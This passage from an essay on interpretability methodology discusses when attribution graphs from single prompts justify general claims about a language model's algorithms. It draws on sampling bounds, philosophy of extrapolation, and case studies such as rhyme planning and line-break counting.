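
The two swaps would show how Pythia handles an adverb in the sentences researchers test. A general claim also covers untested sentences, and the evidence needed to support it depends on exactly what researchers are claiming.

### Four claims of increasing strength

People could make at least four different claims after studying the carrot couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "rabbit":

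| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| What happened on this prompt | The model chose "rabbit" before starting the second line | A graph, with interventions on the original model that confirm its main steps |
| What the model can do | The model can plan a rhyme | One confirmed case in which it did so without help from an intervention |
| How often it does it | The model plans in about half of its couplets | A random sample from a stated set of prompts, a test for planning chosen in advance, and a count of the unclear results |
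| Which algorithm it uses over a stated domain | For any couplet, the model picks a rhyme at the line break and writes towards it | All of the above, plus a procedure that correctly predicts outputs and errors on new prompts, and interventions that confirm how its steps connect |

One confirmed case is enough to show that the model can plan a couplet, but even a perfect account of the carrot couplet doesn't show how many others it plans.

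Knowing the algorithm also takes more than knowing that a mechanism appears often. Even if researchers found planned words in every couplet they examined, other processes might also affect the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found several paths working in parallel on almost every prompt they investigated, some of them in competition. Knowing the algorithm would require knowing how the model combines these paths.

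The ranking only holds for a fixed domain. A claim about the algorithm for two-digit sums may be easier to establish than a claim about how often the model plans in poetry, because researchers can list all 10,000 sums.

### What a random sample shows

Suppose researchers draw n prompts at random from a stated domain and find the same mechanism on all of them. If a share p of the prompts in the domain are exceptions, the probability of drawing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05:

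p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Prompts, all showing the mechanism | Upper bound on the share of exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If sampling is the only justification for a general claim, one prompt rules out almost nothing. Even 299 prompts without an exception are compatible with 10,000 exceptions in a million uses.

The formula also assumes that the draw is random and that the test for the mechanism is error-free. A thousand prompts from one template are a sample of only that template, which matters because some models' circuits cluster by template.

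Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, provide some of the best evidence so far on how often graphs contain the middle step. They wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with an American state as the middle step and half with a country, and made a graph of Gemma-2-2B's answer to each. The language model GPT-5 mini then sorted the features into groups, and produced a group for the middle step on 97 of the 100 prompts. People checked the other three graphs and found features that fit the middle step in two.

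If these questions were a random sample, three failures in 100 would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 7.6%. But the team wrote the questions, so the result mainly applies to similar ones. GPT-5 mini was also given each question and Gemma's three most likely answers, which could have biased it toward finding "Texas". This is less of a worry because setting the group's features to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it.

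The same effects appeared on questions that Gemma answered wrongly. So the middle step can be present and influential even when the model fails, and counting how often it appears does not show the model's whole procedure.

### When one case is enough

Scientists sometimes generalise from one case. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of a compound does not need to measure more, because there is good reason to think that all pure samples of that compound melt at the same temperature.

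A simple calculation shows how much depends on such a reason. Suppose a researcher gives a 50% chance that the model uses a certain mechanism on any given prompt. Let h be the researcher's probability that the model treats all prompts in the domain alike. If it doesn't, each prompt is a separate coin toss. After the researcher finds the mechanism on one prompt, the probability of finding it on the next is

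h + (1 − h) × 0.5

If the probability h that the prompts are alike is 0.9, a second prompt has a 95% chance of matching the first. If h is zero, the chance is still 50%, the same as without the first result. The first result doesn't change h, because it was equally likely whether or not the prompts are alike. A second matching result would raise an h of 0.5 to about 0.67. A single graph therefore can't show that the prompts are alike, but it can support a general claim if there is already a reason to think they are.

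Philosophers and psychologists have looked for such reasons in other fields, and three of their proposals are helpful for prompts.

### Woodward on invariance

The philosopher James Woodward holds that a generalisation can explain things without being a universal law, but it must be invariant, meaning it would still hold under some range of interventions on its variables. For example, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it, until they stretch it too far. The rule explains the spring's behaviour within that range, and we can find the range by experimenting on one spring.

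Interventions on features are experiments of the same type. When researchers replace the Texas features with features for California and then for other places, they test how far the link between the state and the answer holds on the Dallas prompt. Woodward's account also suggests that it is better to report the range of changes over which the link holds than one striking success.

The parallel fails when the prompt changes. Woodward distinguishes interventions on the variables in a relationship from changes in the background conditions. Replacing the Texas features is an intervention on a variable, while a new prompt can also change the background. If a relationship holds under an intervention, that is only weak evidence that it will hold when the background changes. The evidence is weaker still in experiments that freeze attention, because they keep part of the background constant and could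 make the relationship look more robust than it is.

### Steel on extrapolation

Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) is about studying one population to learn about another, such as studying rats to learn about humans. Trott reviews it in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* with research on language models in mind.

The simplest policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a finding carries over to other cases unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least, because they will know of few differences between the cases. Anyone who assumes that the Dallas graph applies to other cities because nobody has found a difference makes the same mistake.

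Checking that the two cases work in the same way could solve this problem, but it can also make the first case unnecessary, which Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi (2019) gives an example where X causes Y in one population by way of Z, and researchers want to know whether X causes Y in another. If they first establish that X causes Z and Z causes Y in the second population, they have their answer without the first. Similarly, a researcher who traced the prompt about Houston to check that it works like the one about Dallas would no longer need the Dallas graph.

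Steel's solution is to compare the two cases only at the stages where they are likely to differ in important ways. Aflatoxins, which are poisons made by mould, cause liver cancer in rats but not in mice, and testing them on people would be unethical. Researchers instead compared how the three species process the toxins. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice broke the toxins down very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide to humans without following the whole process in people.

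This approach could work well for prompts. In the indirect object task, the model's method is most likely to differ between prompts in how head (9,9) finds the recipient's name. Recording the signals to that head on thousands of sentences is much less work than tracing the full circuit for each one.

Khosrowi's account of how populations differ helps to say what such a check should look for. Two prompts can differ at three levels:

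- **Values.** The Houston prompt might go through the same steps with a different city. This is harmless.
- **Strengths.** The steps might be the same, but the direct route from city to capital might contribute more and the route through the state less.
- **Structure.** The route through the state might be missing. In that case the Dallas graph gives the wrong explanation, even if the answer is still "Austin".

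As Khosrowi describes Steel's method, the best stages to compare are bottlenecks near the outcome, through which every effect has to pass. But a language model has few useful bottlenecks, because later layers can read directly from earlier ones and several paths usually run in parallel. The output is a bottleneck, but a model can produce the same output for two prompts for different reasons.

Researchers who study language models are better off than toxicologists in another respect. They can run any experiment they like on any prompt they can write, so the circle is a problem only for prompts they don't have yet, such as those users will write next year. Those prompts are usually the reason for wanting a general claim.

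Khosrowi distinguishes finding the cause of an effect that has already occurred from predicting the effect of something nobody has tried yet. He argues that Steel's method is not much help with prediction if researchers have only the observational data that economists prefer. By the same reasoning, a mechanism found on one prompt may be a good lead for someone investigating a similar error, but a much weaker basis for promising that the error won't happen again.

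### Caramazza and McCloskey on single patients

In the 1980s, the neuropsychologists Alfonso Caramazza and Michael McCloskey argued for relying unusually heavily on single cases. Their field infers how the normal mind works from people with brain damage, and they said it should study patients one at a time, because two people with the same diagnosis may have lost different mental components. Researchers can find out which components a patient has lost only by studying that patient, and an average over a group may not describe anyone in it. Rai and colleagues object to averaging over prompts for a very similar reason.

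The argument assumes universality, meaning that all people without brain damage have the same system for the task in question. A finding about one patient's damaged system can then count as a finding about everyone's normal one. Critics attacked this assumption. *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* points out that patients may differ because they already differed before the damage. In *The case against the case against group studies*, Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989) recommended asking how best to form the abstractions that a theory needs, instead of arguing about whether to study single patients or groups.

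Prompts only partly meet the universality assumption. Unlike people, who all have different brains, prompts all go through the same weights, so the same parts are always available. But a claim about the algorithm also requires the model to use those parts in the same way on each prompt, and GPT-2 Small finds the recipient differently depending on which name comes first. The parallel therefore supports inferences from one prompt to what the model contains, but not to what it does on other prompts.

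Universality is as doubtful between models as it is between people. Franco and colleagues found that circuits for the same sentences clustered by name order in one model and by wording in another.

Caramazza also assumed that brain damage changes the normal system locally and leaves the rest unchanged. Drawing conclusions from interventions on features requires a similar assumption. When researchers push a feature to several times its normal activation, the model may enter a state that no prompt would produce, and its response may reveal little about how it normally works.

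### Which graphs get published

All of this assumes that published graphs are representative, but Lindsey and colleagues, for example, drew their case studies from the prompts that gave them insight, about a quarter of those they tried.

Studying only readable graphs can matter more than sample size. Suppose researchers examine 59 randomly chosen readable graphs and find the same mechanism in all of them. They can then say with 95% confidence that exceptions make up at most 5% of readable graphs. But if only a quarter of prompts give readable graphs, the mechanism could be missing from all the other prompts, and exceptions could make up as much as 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.05, or about 76%, of all prompts.

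That is the worst case. The 5% bound would apply to every prompt if readability were unrelated to the mechanism, but the two are probably related, because a graph with frozen attention is hard to read when the important computation happens in the attention heads. Published graphs therefore probably over-represent mechanisms that work mainly through MLP features.

Patel and colleagues filtered their graphs even more heavily in another experiment. They collected 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia, leaving out those where the next word was too predictable or uninformative, and had GPT-5 mini annotate a graph for each one. A second language model rated how interesting the graphs were. The team reviewed the 10 highest-rated graphs by hand and presented two.

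One of these was for "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma-2-2B continued with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active, although the passage doesn't mention water. The model's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River", so these features may already have represented the river it was about to name. The other graph had separate groups of features for several categories of Academy Award, which suggests that the model represented several possible endings at once.

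The two graphs are leads for further study. Patel and colleagues present the search as a proof of concept and did not test either interpretation with interventions. Two in 1,000 is not the share of graphs that make sense, because the filter selected surprising graphs and nobody reviewed the other 990 by hand. It is also not the share of prompts on which the model plans.

However, their method could help correct the problem. Annotation cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a denser one, or between $15 and $180 for 299 graphs. A person who needs one to two hours per graph would take 300 to 600 hours. So researchers can afford to annotate a random sample and report every result, including the graphs that made no sense.

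The annotations are not yet good enough for arithmetic, where the labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier work had found. The method also ignores the connections between features when it groups them, so someone would still have to check that the groups interact in the same way across graphs.

### Pooling graphs over paraphrases

Another way to depend less on one prompt is to combine graphs from several wordings. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, include a tool for this with a method for finding the features involved in a fact. The method edits the fact in the model's weights, for instance by moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and compares the graphs from before and after. The tool repeats the comparison over several phrasings:

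1. For each phrasing, it adds up a feature's scores at all positions in the text and divides by the median score for that phrasing.
2. It discards any feature whose activity rose on some phrasings and fell on others.
3. It combines the remaining scores s₁ to s_m, one for each of m phrasings, with a power mean: pooled score = [ (s₁^ρ + … + s_m^ρ) ÷ m ]^(1/ρ).

Setting ρ to ½ gives a score called BREADTH, which favours features that recur across phrasings. Setting it to 2 gives PEAK, which favours features that change a lot on even one phrasing. Suppose feature A scores 1 on each of four phrasings, while feature B scores 4 on one and 0 on the rest. A's pooled score is 1 under both settings. B's is (2 ÷ 4)², or 0.25, for BREADTH and the square root of 16 ÷ 4, or 2, for PEAK. A therefore ranks higher under BREADTH, and B ranks higher under PEAK.

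Friedman and Song released this tool without evaluating it. BREADTH seems the more useful setting for a general claim, but a high score would show only that a feature matters across several wordings of one fact. The pooled list contains no connections between features, so it doesn't show a procedure. Discarding inconsistent features can also remove useful evidence, because a feature that rises on one phrasing and falls on another might be the best clue that the model handles the two differently.

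Recurrence can also mislead in other ways. Friedman and Song compared the top features for 25 different edits, with one prompt each. One feature recurred only in edits to French facts, as one would hope. Another was among the top features for 12 largely unrelated edits, and they suspect it reflects the editing procedure rather than any fact.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) pools across prompts at an earlier stage, when grouping components into supernodes. For each pair of neurons, the method compares which words in the prompt activate them and which outputs they promote. It averages this similarity over all the prompts where both neurons appear in the circuit, then groups neurons that tend to play the same role. This makes the groups less dependent on any one prompt. But if a pair appears together in only one prompt's circuit, its score comes from that prompt alone and counts as much as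 an average over a hundred prompts. The paper lists several uninvestigated questions, including whether a circuit supports generalisations about other outputs.

### From one prompt to an account of line breaks

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) goes further than most papers from a single graph to a general account. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. This is harder than it looks because the model receives text as tokens, without direct information about how many characters they contain.

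In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, the line width is 50 characters. The current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with its space and full stop. The model correctly predicts a line break. In the graph, features for the current position and for the width of the previous line lead to features for the distance from the limit. These combine with features for the planned word to promote the break. They call the graph "a kind of execution trace", which fits Creel's run transparency well.

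They then tested the account on much more text, removing the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and putting them back at 28 widths from 15 to 150 characters. In the original graph, one feature had seemed to fire between about 35 and 55 characters into a line, and another between 45 and 65. The team averaged every feature's activity at each position and found a family of ten such features that together covered the whole line. The model's internal activity for different character counts lies along a curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation.

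Removing those six dimensions greatly increased the model's prediction loss where the next token was a line break but had little effect elsewhere. On the aluminum prompt, replacing the activity that represented the model's count with the average activity for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

The best reason to think that the account applies to other widths comes from the weights, and a single graph cannot provide this kind of reason. Certain attention heads, which the team calls boundary heads, transform the representation of the current count so that it lines up with the representation of a slightly larger width. These heads attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. The same transformation works for many widths, so two prompts with different widths differ mainly in the values that go into it. In Khosrowi's terms, this difference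 is harmless.

One boundary head cannot give a precise estimate of how many characters are left before the limit, because its output is about the same with 5 left as with 17. After finding the first head, the team correctly predicted that there would be others. They found several that respond most strongly at different distances from the limit, and together these give a precise estimate.

The account also predicted an error that someone who knew only that the model is good at breaking lines would not have expected. In records of changes to code, the symbols "@@" can mark a place where counting should restart, and some of the heads involved in counting attend to them. The team therefore inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such meaning. The heads attended to it, and the model became much less likely to break the line. Most of the 180 character pairs the team tried had only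 a moderate effect. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly associated with code or used as separators, and pairs that distracted the heads more tended to disrupt it more.

Of the four claims, the study establishes what happened on the aluminum prompt and what the model can do. The domain is clear, and by the third line the model predicted breaks accurately at every width. The study is less informative about how often the model uses this mechanism, because most of the internal measurements are averages over many passages and could hide a minority that the model handled differently. The team could check this by drawing 299 passages at random, changing the count in each, and recording how often the break moved as predicted.

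The account of the line-breaking algorithm is strong on how the model detects the end of the line, where the evidence combines weights, interventions and successful predictions. The last step, comparing the space left with the length of the next word, is less certain. A simple rule based on the team's geometric account separated real breaks from other positions with a score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The team did not determine how the model works out the width from several earlier lines of different lengths, or how it handles documents whose width changes or words that span several tokens. The account therefore covers constant-width prose much better than line breaking in general.

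The team still needed the graph. They had first tried to study line breaking without one and made little progress, partly because they did not know which quantities to look for. But even once they had the features, they could not tell what many of the features did until they tested them on the specially prepared text.

Gurnee and colleagues also chose a task that the model does very well and that was common in its training data, and they suspect that this is why the mechanism was so clear. Their success is therefore weak evidence that other behaviours, such as refusing a request, have equally clear mechanisms. Other models may also differ. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same behaviour in models from several open families and found that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.
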